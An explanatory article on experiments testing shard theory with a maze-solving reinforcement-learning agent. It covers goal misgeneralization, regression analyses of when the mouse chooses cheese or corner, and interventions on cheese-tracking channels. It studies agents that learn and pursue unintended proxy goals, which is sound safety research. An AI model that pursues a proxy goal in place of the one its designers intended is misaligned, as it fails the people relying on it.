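# Experimental tests of shard theory in maze-solving and game-playing agents

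## What was being tested, and on which agents?

Shard theory is a hypothesis about the goals an agent acquires through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Its main proponents, the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, hold that such an agent acquires several goals, each active in particular situations, and that a single fixed objective usually describes it badly. This is hard to check in people and large AI systems, so from 2023 a small group of researchers tested it on neural networks that play simple games. The best known of these guides a cartoon mouse through mazes. During training, it was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the maze's top-right corner. When experimenters later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy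 Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, investigated what inside the network produces this behaviour.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward, which the designer sets up so that good outcomes score highly. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into probabilities for the next action, and a neural network that computes this rule is a policy network. Training makes many small changes to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

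Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, a reward r that arrives after t steps is worth γ^t × r at the start. The maze agents trained with γ = 0.999 and a reward of 10 for the cheese, so cheese 50 steps away along the corridors was worth about 9.51, and cheese 100 steps away about 9.05. An agent that cared only about discounted reward would be indifferent between cheese just behind a wall and cheese on the far side of the maze if the walk to each were equally long. This matters for the behavioural tests, where straight-line distance (ignoring walls) and path distance (along the corridors) are rival explanations for the agents' behaviour.

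The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a policy together with a value estimate, a forecast of the discounted reward still to come from the agent's present position. PPO raises an action's probability if it turns out better than the forecast and lowers it if it turns out worse. The forecast also lets PPO reinforce moves made long before any reward arrives. For example, a step from a position with a forecast of 8 to one with a forecast of 9 immediately counts as a success. "Proximal" refers to a limit on each update. With the setting used for the mazes, PPO stops pushing an action's probability further once it has moved about 20 per cent from its old value in the favoured direction. A small bonus for randomness keeps the policy from becoming completely predictable, so the same maze can end differently on two attempts.

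### Shard theory and its rivals

The maze network never receives the reward as an input. Reward affects it only by changing its weights, and shard theory builds on this. According to the theory's proponents, each rewarded episode strengthens the computations that led the agent to act as it did, and those computations later have most influence in situations that resemble the ones in which they were strengthened. A shard is a tendency, formed in this way, to pursue something, and it influences decisions more in some situations than in others. Turner's team compared the agent's decision to a vote among coalitions of simple sub-modules whose voting power shifts with the context. For the mouse, they hypothesized a cheese shard and a top-right-corner shard. The cheese shard should be strongest when the cheese is close to both the mouse and the corner, because the mouse had always collected its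 reward in that setting.

When a reader asked in 2023 what the maze work had to do with any of this, Turner answered with a list of claims. Four of them are about agents:

- An agent will have several goals, and the situation determines which of them are active.
- An observer can predict which goals a situation will activate by looking at the past reward events that bear on it, for example by asking whether the cheese is near the top-right corner.
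- Each goal consists of small circuits, or "subshards", that an experimenter can activate or alter separately.
- An observer can predict which goals an agent will form from its reinforcement schedule, meaning what earned reward in training and under what circumstances.

Turner also claimed that it is useful to think of agents as having several contextual goals instead of "optimizing for a fixed objective".

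Some of these claims could be proved wrong much more easily than others. If "goal" means little more than "place the mouse tends to go", the first claim is true of almost any agent that goes to different places in different mazes. The predictive claims are harder to meet, because someone has to make a forecast before watching the agent, and it has to differ from the forecasts of other theories. The claim about subshards can only be tested by looking inside the network and changing parts of it.

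Before publishing any results, Turner (who posts as TurnTrout) asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to divide their confidence among three accounts of the network. It might plan toward a single objective, have several goals that depend on context, or have something "weirder" than both.

In the simplest single-objective account, the agent's one learned objective is to reach the top-right corner, so it would go there in every maze and collect cheese only by accident. In a subtler version, the agent might assign fixed values to both the cheese and the corner and weigh them against distance, which could look from outside very much like having two goals. A competing account is that training produces something close to a reward maximiser. The reward for reaching the cheese is 10 wherever it lies, so a capable reward maximiser would go to the cheese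 in every maze, and a trip to the empty corner would have to be a failure of skill.

The last rival view is that goals are the wrong way to describe what the network learns. One respondent to the questionnaire gave 99 per cent to "something weirder" and 0.5 per cent to the single objective. This respondent expected the network to learn both a procedure that spreads information outward through the corridors from the cheese and the mouse, and rules of thumb such as getting to the top right first. The spreading procedure would guide the mouse near the cheese, and the rules of thumb would guide it beyond some distance. This forecast of behaviour is hard to distinguish from shard theory's. The dispute is over whether calling these procedures goals helps anyone predict or control the network, and settling it takes experiments on the network's internal parts as well as observations of the mouse.

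### Goal misgeneralization

Turner's team took the trained network from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), a paper written to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. In this kind of failure, an agent stays competent in unfamiliar conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant to teach. Agents can also fail in unfamiliar conditions by losing their competence, for example by bumping into walls or freezing. Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, R, and the reward the agent appears to pursue afterwards its behavioural objective, R′.

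"Appears to pursue" is vague, and they offer a way to make it exact. Take a path τ that the agent has followed, and ask how probable it is under two hypotheses. The "agent" hypothesis is that τ came from something pursuing a reward function, and the "device" hypothesis is that it came from a fixed rule linking observations to actions, with no goal behind it. Each probability is an average over all the candidates, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand (η):

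p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Goal misgeneralization has occurred if reward in the new environment is low and p_agent exceeds p_device on average. These probabilities can be computed in a toy grid world of 20 × 20 squares. For paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, the negative log-probability (lower means more probable) was 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis, strongly favouring the agent hypothesis. For a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random when started elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, favouring the device hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger and more complex environments, so their claim that the maze network pursues the corner rests on observing where it goes.

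The definition allows only one R′ at a time, so it suits an agent that always goes to the corner. It doesn't fit as well when an agent goes to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in the next, unless a single R′ can cover both cases.

Langosco and colleagues say the failure requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy, a feature that correlates with the intended objective in training but not later. Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level. When they moved the coin, the trained agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)*, Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within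 the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

In CoinRun, the agent's value estimate was highest when the agent stood against the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The policy was not aiming for the wall, however. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The policy and the value estimate had learned different proxies from the same training, so an agent's value estimate is an unreliable guide to what its policy pursues.

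### The mazes

According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the maze version of the test goes back to a navigation task that Evan Hubinger proposed in 2019, in which a location could stand in for the goal. Langosco and colleagues built it by modifying the maze game in Procgen, OpenAI's suite of games with procedurally generated levels. Each maze is square, with an odd number of cells per side from 3 to 25, and the program pads smaller mazes with wall to fill a 25 × 25 grid. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 500 steps, according to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

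The mazes contain no loops and no sealed-off areas, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. The mouse chooses between the cheese and the top-right corner at the decision square, where its paths to the two split. A maze has at most one decision square, and has none if the cheese lies on the way to the corner. In that case, the mouse's route doesn't show which of the two it was heading for.

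### The network

At each step the network receives a 64 × 64 colour image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right, or stay put. It has no memory of earlier steps, so if it heads for the corner in one maze and for the cheese in another, the difference must come from the current image or from the randomness of its choices.

The network's 3.5 million weights are mostly in and after a stack of 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and computes one number at each position from the patch beneath the filter. These numbers are called activations, and they exist only while the network processes a given input. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, the response of a filter that detects cheese moves with the cheese. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces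 a grid of activations called a channel.

The layers form three large blocks, following the design of IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement-learning system. Each large block has one convolutional layer, then a pooling step that shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, then two residual blocks with two convolutional layers each. A residual block computes a function F of its input x and adds the input back, so its output is x + F(x). This residual addition lets information pass through the block unchanged, with F(x) added as a correction. Between layers, the network also applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Because residual addition carries x around the ReLU, negative activations can still affect later layers.

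Nearly all the later experiments on this network intervene at one point about halfway through, just after the first residual block of the second large block. At that point the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16, or 32,768 activations. Sixteen positions cover 25 maze squares in each direction, so an activation corresponds only roughly to a spot in the maze. By this stage, a pixel in the corner of the image can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 positions, and a pixel in the middle about 100. Fully connected layers combine information from all positions only after the third block, and they feed two outputs, one for the policy and one for the value estimate. Turner has argued that an explicit search through possible routes would be very awkward to represent in a network built like this. If so, that is some evidence against the view that the network plans toward a single objective, though a network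 can act consistently on one objective without any search.

### Fifteen training regimes

Langosco and colleagues first describe a version in which the cheese is always in the top-right corner. They then varied its position. Mini and colleagues report that there were fifteen networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, and that network n trained with the cheese on a random open square in the top-right n × n region. Every network had the same architecture and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes.

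Langosco and colleagues then tested the networks on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. Success rose with the size of the training region, but the networks kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the experimenters found somewhat surprising. Mini and colleagues report that the 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares at all. The 5 × 5 network's mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. An earlier count by the same team gave 69.1 per cent. When a reader guessed that the 15 × 15 network would succeed more than 95 per cent of the time, Turner called it a nice prediction, though he had found a few videos in which even that network's mouse missed the cheese.

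The high scores at the top end are less impressive than they look, because seven of the twelve possible maze sizes fit entirely inside a 15 × 15 region. In mazes of those sizes, the network had already trained with the cheese in every part. A 5 × 5 region covers only the two smallest sizes and takes up 4 per cent of the largest, so most of the test mazes required the 5 × 5 network to do something it had not trained on.

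Mini and colleagues concentrated on this 5 × 5 network because it misgeneralizes, is large enough to be a challenge to understand, and behaves in ways that are easy to see as a trade-off between places in the maze. It was also the first network they looked at, chosen because they expected it to be interesting. It can't be taken as typical of trained agents. A network that nearly always finds the cheese, or one that ignores distant cheese altogether, shows much less sign of competing goals. One critic of the project predicted that small improvements to the training would produce a pure cheese-finder, but Turner expected that many such changes would not.

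In the 1 × 1 network's training, the cheese was always in the corner, so a policy that ignored cheese could have earned full reward. This was not true of the 5 × 5 network, which is another difference that matters for shard theory. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gives the payoffs as 10 for reaching the cheese and 0 for every other action, so a mouse that walked to an empty corner and stayed there got nothing. The corner was also usually empty. According to *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, the maze generator always leaves certain squares open in a regular pattern, which puts at least nine open squares in the region in any maze larger than 5 × 5. If the cheese was equally likely to land on each open square, it was in the exact corner in at most one in nine of these mazes.

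The mouse also could not have reliably reached the cheese by walking to the corner and then looking for it. One respondent to TurnTrout's questionnaire pointed out that two long branches of a maze may both end in the top right, with the cheese in only one of them. A mouse that took the wrong branch would have to go most of the way back. Yet by the end of training the network reached the cheese reliably, so it must have been using the cheese's position as well as the corner's.

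The network probably acquired a pull toward the corner partly because, in most training mazes, a move toward the corner was also a move toward the cheese. Such moves would have raised the value estimate, and PPO would have strengthened them whether or not the cheese had influenced the choice. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* adds what it calls a wild guess, that the network may have first learned to go to the corner and then gradually shifted toward the cheese. Training may have stopped once the network was succeeding every time, with the old goal still partly in place.

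## When does the agent go to the cheese, and when to the corner?

In most of the mazes that forced a choice between the cheese and the top-right corner, the 5 × 5 network's mouse reached the cheese. When it didn't, it usually headed toward the top right. If shard theory is right, the outcome should depend on how closely a maze resembles those in which the mouse was rewarded. Mini and colleagues tested for this by plotting the policy, fitting statistical models to thousands of runs, and redrawing mazes by hand.

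### Plotting the policy

Mini and colleagues used vector fields to show how the mouse tends to move from every open square of a maze, because a video of one run shows only one path, which depends partly on chance. To make a vector field, they placed the mouse on each open square in turn, ran the network once, and drew an arrow on the square. The arrow's horizontal part is P(right) − P(left) and its vertical part is P(up) − P(down). If the network gives 60 per cent to right, 10 to left, 20 to up, and 5 each to down and staying put, the arrow has coordinates (0.5, 0.15) and points mostly to the right. The network has no memory, so the arrow on a square is the same however the mouse got there.

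Each arrow reduces five probabilities to two coordinates, so some information is lost. On a square with no visible arrow, the mouse might stay put or be equally likely to go left and right. The team still found the plots good enough for judging behaviour by eye.

In some mazes the arrows lead from the starting square to the cheese. In others they lead toward the top-right corner and turn to the cheese only when they are close to it. In one published maze, the mouse heads for the corner from a square three north of the cheese. The team chose these mazes because they were interesting and legible, and conceded in a footnote that the selection gives a "somewhat slanted view", because the mouse goes to the cheese in many test mazes. The plots therefore show that both behaviours occur, but not how often.

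In several mazes the mouse went to neither place. In one that the team used often, it settled well below the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed such mazes as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals are richer than those two.

They didn't say what the additional goals are, however, and a crude tendency to move up and right could also leave the mouse stranded short of the corner. These mazes are good evidence that the mouse isn't always trying to reach either the cheese or the exact corner, but weaker evidence for a third goal, because nobody had a rule that predicted where the mouse would stop. In the later paper, Mini and colleagues wrote more cautiously of "at least two" objectives.

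The statistical models predict only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so a stranded run that ended halfway up the right-hand side counts the same as a run that ended in the corner.

### Eleven ways to measure a maze

For the main analysis, the team ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the historical goal region. Cheese inside the region would not have tested behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and would probably have been only a few steps from the decision square.

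They then measured each maze in eleven ways. Ten of the measurements are distances between five pairs of landmarks, each measured both along the corridors and in a straight line. One pair is the cheese and the decision square. The other four join either the cheese or the decision square to either the top-right square or the top-right 5 × 5 region. The eleventh is the cheese's straight-line distance from the bottom-left of the game grid. It shows less precisely how far up and right the cheese is, but the network could in principle use it without working out where a particular maze's corner is.

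To connect these features to the outcome, the team used logistic regression, which gives each feature x a coefficient b and adds up a score:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …  and  P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A negative coefficient means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grows. The fitting procedure included an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and can push the coefficient of an unhelpful feature to exactly zero. The team fitted each model on a random 80 per cent of the mazes, tested it on the other 20 per cent, and averaged the results over many such splits.

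Always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese is right 71.4 per cent of the time, so a model has to beat that figure. On their own, six of the eleven features did better than this baseline and five did slightly worse, at 70.8 to 71.3 per cent. All six measure how far the cheese is from something else, and each had a negative coefficient. None of the four distances between the decision square and the corner helped by itself, although the team's early impression from videos had been that the mouse would favour the cheese when it made its choice nearer the corner.

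| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with all six | Coefficient with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to 5 × 5 region, straight line | 77.5% | +0.282 | – |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% | −0.523 | −0.516 |
| Cheese to decision square, path | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Cheese to 5 × 5 region, path | 73.5% | −0.003 | – |
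| Cheese to top-right square, path | 73.2% | +1.142 | – |

With all six features, accuracy rose to 84.1 per cent. The team kept three of them because of the signs of the coefficients, and those three alone reached 82.4 per cent, cutting the error rate from 28.6 to 17.6 per cent. No model could remove all of the remaining errors, since the mouse's choices are partly random and the team sampled only one run per maze.

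Mini and colleagues took this predictability as evidence that the policy pursues different goals under different conditions. The regressions alone don't establish this, because a mouse following one consistent rule would also be predictable. Whether one objective could produce these particular distance effects is a separate question.

The team's first post gives different numbers. For that post, Mini and colleagues fitted a model on 8,000 mazes, tested it on 2,000 more, and reported 83.3 per cent accuracy against a baseline of 69.1 per cent. The accuracy differs at least partly because that model had a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5 × 5 region. The baseline differs because the mouse got the cheese less often in those runs, and neither publication explains why.

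### One prediction worked through

To turn the three coefficients into a probability, one has to know the units of the features, and the publications don't give them. Plain maze squares can't be right. Suppose that the cheese is 10 squares from the corner, 8 steps from the decision square, and 5 squares from the decision square in a straight line. With the published intercept of 1.355, the score would be

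z = 1.355 − (1.405 × 10) − (0.577 × 8) − (0.516 × 5) ≈ −19.9

This gives the mouse about two chances in a billion of reaching the cheese, when in fact it succeeds in most mazes.

The numbers make sense if the team standardised each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies). A value of 0 then means an average maze, and 1 means one standard deviation farther than average. If the three features were standardised this way and have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the coefficients and the published correlation between the two distances to the decision square imply an average probability of about 71 per cent, which agrees with the observed 71.4 per cent.

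On this reading, a maze that is average in all three respects has z = 1.355, and the mouse reaches the cheese with a probability of just under 80 per cent. Now take a maze in which the cheese is one standard deviation farther than average from the corner, the path to it is one standard deviation longer, and its straight-line distance from the decision square is half a standard deviation greater:

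z = 1.355 − 1.405 − 0.577 − 0.258 ≈ −0.89

The probability that the mouse gets the cheese falls to about 29 per cent, so the model predicts that it won't. If both distances from the decision square stay the same but the cheese is one standard deviation closer than average to the corner, the probability is about 87 per cent.

Mini and colleagues warn that coefficient magnitudes are "often contingent and unreliable", and they base their argument on which coefficients are negative and how stable those signs are.

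### Distances that overlap

The coefficients' magnitudes are unreliable because the features are correlated. Cheese that is a long walk from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line, and the correlation between these two distances is 0.886. When two features rise and fall together, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little change in its predictions, so even the sign of a coefficient can mislead. Dan Braun, a reader, raised this problem, called multicollinearity, soon after the first post. Two members of the team, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, responded in a follow-up post in April 2023.

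Peli and Alex first measured the overlap with the variance inflation factor. A feature's factor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other features predict. If the third feature is ignored, a correlation of 0.886 gives an R² of about 0.785 and a factor of about 4.65. They report 4.64 for the path distance from the decision square to the cheese and 4.66 for the straight-line distance, both above 4, which they treat as a warning. A factor of that size makes the uncertainty in a coefficient a little more than twice as wide as it would be without the overlap. The cheese's straight-line distance to the corner had a factor of only 1.05, so it is almost independent of the other two features in the model.

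The full set of six is much worse. In the paper, the straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the top-right 5 × 5 region both have factors of about 108, because they are nearly the same measurement. Readers can therefore learn very little about either distance from the table above, where one has a positive coefficient and the other a large negative one.

On a statistician's advice, Peli and Alex checked whether any regression coefficients changed sign. Each of the six distances had a negative coefficient when used alone, so they distrusted any feature whose coefficient turned positive or shrank to almost nothing when other features were included. Over 2,000 random splits of the data, only the three retained features kept their negative signs. In 200 further regressions on random subsets of features, the coefficients for the two distances between the decision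 square and the cheese never changed sign. The paper reports the same for the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner, but the follow-up post mentions a few sign flips. These are not surprising, since some subsets would have contained both near-duplicate measurements.

The paper's table of six coefficients gives +0.523 for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, but this must be a misprint for −0.523, the value in the follow-up post. The paper's text lists this feature among the three whose signs never flipped, and Peli and Alex got −0.515 and −0.419 for it with two other combinations of features.

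These checks are weaker than 2,000 independent tests would be, because all the splits reuse the same 5,239 mazes. A quirk of that sample would appear in nearly every split. A second batch of 10,000 runs was a better test, and it reproduced the pattern of flips and the ranking of the features. Peli and Alex call the procedure non-rigorous, and they had been told that no rigorous method would be quick to apply.

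### What the discarded features may have shown

The sign-flip rule might also have discarded a real effect. Adding the path distance from the cheese to the top-right square raised the three-feature model's accuracy from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent, but the added feature's coefficient was +1.099, and Peli and Alex set the feature aside because it matched no intuitive mechanism.

The geometry of the mazes suggests an explanation. The mazes have no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, and its length is the sum of the two branches. The regression already controls for the length of the branch to the cheese, so a longer path between cheese and corner means a longer branch to the corner. The positive coefficient therefore means that the mouse is more likely to get the cheese when the corner is farther from the decision square.

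The fourth feature in the first post had puzzled the team in the same way. They had expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the 5 × 5 region, but the coefficient was positive (+1.326). A reader of Mini and colleagues pointed out that a positive coefficient makes sense if distance discourages the mouse generally, because a longer walk to the corner makes the mouse less likely to go there and so more likely to go to the cheese.

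Peli and Alex concluded that the fourth feature was a statistical artefact. They may be right, since no distance from the decision square to the corner predicts anything on its own. But a feature that is useless on its own can be informative once the model accounts for where the cheese is. The three retained distances passed a strict filter, but they may not be a complete list of what influences the mouse.

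### Removing one feature at a time

Another way to judge a feature is to leave it out and see how much accuracy falls. Without the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner, accuracy dropped from 82.4 to 75.9 per cent, by far the largest loss. Without the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, it dropped to 81.9, and without the straight-line distance between them, it dropped to 81.7.

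By this measure, path distance looks no more important than straight-line distance, because the two provide much of the same information. With the cheese's distance to the corner as the only feature, accuracy was 77.3 per cent. Adding both distances between the decision square and the cheese raised it by about five points, but once the model had one of them, the other added less than a point. The regressions show that some aspect of the cheese's nearness to the decision square matters, but they do little to settle whether it is path distance, straight-line distance, or both. Separating them requires a maze in which one distance changes and the other doesn't.

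### Redrawing the mazes

The team used a graphical editor to move walls and cheese and see the vector field for the altered maze. In one kind of edit, they rerouted the corridors to lengthen the mouse's path from the decision square to the cheese, while keeping every straight-line distance the same. Peli and Alex report that this reliably made the mouse less likely to move toward the cheese.

The experiment with the edits measured the probability that the mouse's first step from the decision square is toward the cheese. This is a better measure of the mouse's choice than how often it reaches the cheese, because a longer path gives it more opportunities to stray. If the mouse had a 1 per cent risk per step of wandering off for good, it would complete a 10-step path about 90 per cent of the time and a 40-step path only about 67 per cent of the time, even if path length had no effect on its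 choice. The first-step probability avoids this problem, so the edits are the best evidence that path distance influences the decision itself.

Mini and colleagues illustrate the effect of the cheese's distance to the corner with two mazes. In one, the cheese is near the corner and the mouse makes a four-square detour to collect it. In the other, the cheese is far from the corner and the mouse won't detour even two squares. The cheese it didn't collect was closer to the mouse both along the corridors and in a straight line, so neither of those distances can explain the difference.

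The team also plotted the mouse's success rate across 10,000 mazes against how far the cheese lay below and to the left of the corner. The mouse always succeeded when the cheese was in the top-right 5 × 5 patch, and its success rate fell with distance, though not linearly. The team posted the plots after a reader asked why position should matter so much to a network whose convolutional filters work the same way everywhere. Position can matter because the fully connected layers near the output treat each position separately.

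Large distances between cheese and corner occur only in large mazes, and maze size is not among the eleven features, so size might account for part of this strongest effect. The results in *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggest how closely distance and size are linked. When the cheese was in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found it 40 per cent of the time in 15 × 15 mazes, but its success rate was extremely low in 25 × 25 mazes. The same study found that one of the network's late channels, which normally helps to indicate the way to the cheese, did so less often as the cheese got farther from the corner. This fits the regressions but doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of size either.

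Peli and Alex say they have extensive but non-rigorous experience editing mazes to change each of these two distances with few side effects. They don't report how many mazes they edited or how often an edit failed. Testing a systematic set of edited mazes, with the changes fixed in advance, would make the causal case much firmer. Still, both the regressions and the edits support each of the two effects.

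### The effect that may not be there

There is much weaker evidence that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese affects the agent's choice, although this effect attracted the most attention. Turner had expected it on shard-theory grounds, and an agent that cared only about discounted reward wouldn't show it. The mouse seemed to respond to straight-line distance as well as the length of the path, which Mini and colleagues listed among their most interesting results in the first post.

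It is hard to edit a maze so that only this distance changes. Moving the cheese usually changes its distance from the corner too, and the corridors need redrawing to keep the walk the same length. Peli and Alex call their results from such edits mixed and limited. In the regressions, dropping the feature lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a test set of roughly 1,050. In the second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not lower accuracy. This surprised them because almost everything else had replicated. They suspected that the effect would show up more clearly in the action probabilities around the decision square than in counts of cheese reached, but they had not done that analysis.

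Mini and colleagues also ran the three-feature regression on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. They used thirteen of the fifteen, with about 550 mazes for each, and left out the 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 networks, which ignore distant cheese.

| Training region | Decision square to cheese, path | Decision square to cheese, straight line | Cheese to corner, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
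| 3 × 3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
| 4 × 4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5 × 5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 6 × 6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7 × 7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8 × 8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
| 9 × 9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10 × 10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
| 11 × 11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12 × 12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13 × 13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
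| 14 × 14 | −0.743 | +0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15 × 15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

The coefficients for path distance and for the cheese's distance to the corner are negative in all thirteen networks. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square is exactly zero in three networks, within 0.05 of zero in two more, and positive in one. It is most strongly negative in the 5 × 5 network, which the team chose to study. If the team had started with the 11 × 11 or 12 × 12 network, they would probably not have found this effect.

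These samples are small enough that chance can change which distance has the larger coefficient, as the 5 × 5 row shows. In the full set of 5,239 mazes, path distance had a slightly larger coefficient than straight-line distance (−0.577 against −0.516). In the smaller sample from the same network, the straight-line coefficient is more than twice as large as the one for path distance. Overlapping features produce this kind of swap, so a zero in the table is weak evidence about any single network, though the pattern across all thirteen is stronger evidence.

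The effect of the cheese's distance to the corner does not appear to weaken as the training region grows. If the effect came from resemblance to training, we might expect it to weaken, because the networks with larger regions had collected cheese much farther from the corner. The comparison is rough because the networks also differ in how often they miss the cheese.

In the follow-up post, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner said they were very confident in the effects of path distance and the cheese's distance to the corner, but called the evidence for an effect of visual proximity to the cheese weak but suggestive. Turner added that the main thing he would have changed about the first post was its presentation of the visual proximity effect as a headline result. Six months later, in the main text of the paper, Mini and colleagues nevertheless wrote that visual proximity to the cheese activates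 the network's pursuit of it. They put their doubts about this variable in an appendix.

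## Where does the network track the cheese, and can changing that redirect it?

According to shard theory, each goal consists of small circuits, or subshards. To test this, Mini and colleagues examined the 128 channels of the layer about halfway through the network. They found eleven channels that track the cheese's location, and they could often redirect the mouse by changing a single number in one of them.

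### Eleven channels out of 128

The search started from the cheese vector, which is the network's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations without cheese. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels where this difference appeared, using a display that redrew the activations whenever someone edited the maze. Channel 55 stood out because it had positive values of around 0.6 where the cheese was and negative values, usually around −0.2, elsewhere. When the cheese moved left, the positive values did too.

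Grietzer then set all of channel 55 to zero and compared the vector fields for dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, and nothing else about its behaviour seemed to change. The effect was probably small because other channels carry the same information. Grietzer and Alex Turner looked through all 128 channels and found ten more whose positive activations move with the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. These ten and channel 55 are the cheese-tracking channels.

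Finding channels by eye favours those in which the cheese is easy to see. A network could also spread the cheese's position across dozens of channels, in a pattern nobody would notice by looking. A channel that visibly follows the cheese might also not affect where the mouse goes.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

The team's hypothesis about the eleven channels fits in a small graph, in which each arrow shows what a computation depends on:

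- image → position of the cheese → 11 cheese-tracking channels → action
- image → 117 other channels → action

On this account, the eleven channels affect the mouse's decision only by carrying the cheese's location, so the walls and everything else in the image must affect it through the other 117 channels.

Lawrence Chan and colleagues had proposed a method called causal scrubbing to test claims like this. If part of a network depends on only one feature of the input, randomising everything else that reaches that part should not change the output. Mini and colleagues did this by resampling, or replacing some activations with those computed on another maze. They took a maze A, generated a random maze B with the cheese at the same place in the image, and stored the network's activations on maze B. Then they placed the mouse on each open square of maze A in turn, ran the network up to the layer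 in question, overwrote the eleven channels with the stored values, and ran the rest of the network.

In this same-cheese condition, the mouse should behave as it did before, even though maze B has different walls. For comparison, the team took activations from random mazes with the cheese somewhere else. In this different-cheese condition, the mouse should act as if someone had moved the cheese in maze A.

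The vector fields mostly matched the hypothesis's predictions. When the cheese in maze B was close to the historical goal region, the mouse in maze A went to the same spot. When the cheese was in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually ignored that spot and headed for the top right, much as it often ignores real cheese in places like that.

The team also checked the network's most probable action at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, different-cheese resampling changed this action in 40 per cent of cases and same-cheese resampling in 11 per cent. That gap is much too large to be chance, but the strict hypothesis predicts no changes in the same-cheese condition. Mini and colleagues concluded that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's position. One candidate is the layout of the walls near the cheese, because each activation at this layer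 depends on a sizeable patch of the image.

The 40 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because it would be below 100 per cent even if the hypothesis were exactly right. The most likely action can stay the same if the mouse was going to the corner anyway, or if the new cheese position lies along the same branch as the old one. A natural comparison would be how often that action changes when someone moves the real cheese to the same places, but Mini and colleagues don't report this.

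### Why the average changes are so small

The team also measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities on every open square, and averaged the changes over 30 mazes. As a control, they repeated this with eleven channels chosen at random from the other 117.

| Channels resampled | Same cheese position | Different cheese position |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
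| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese in maze B matters for the cheese-tracking channels, where the change is about 43 per cent larger in the different-cheese condition. It makes little difference for the random channels, where the change is slightly smaller in that condition.

Turner still thought these numbers were a bit weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. If the eleven channels carried only the cheese's position, the 0.88 per cent should have been close to zero, but it is higher than the 0.60 per cent for random channels, about which the team had made no claims.

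The team suspected that the channels they had picked had an unusually strong influence on the mouse, so any disturbance to them would have a larger effect. To check, they compared channel 55 with a randomly chosen channel, 52. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18 per cent with the cheese in the same position and 0.31 per cent with it elsewhere. For channel 52, both figures were 0.06 per cent. This supports their explanation, but they compared only two channels.

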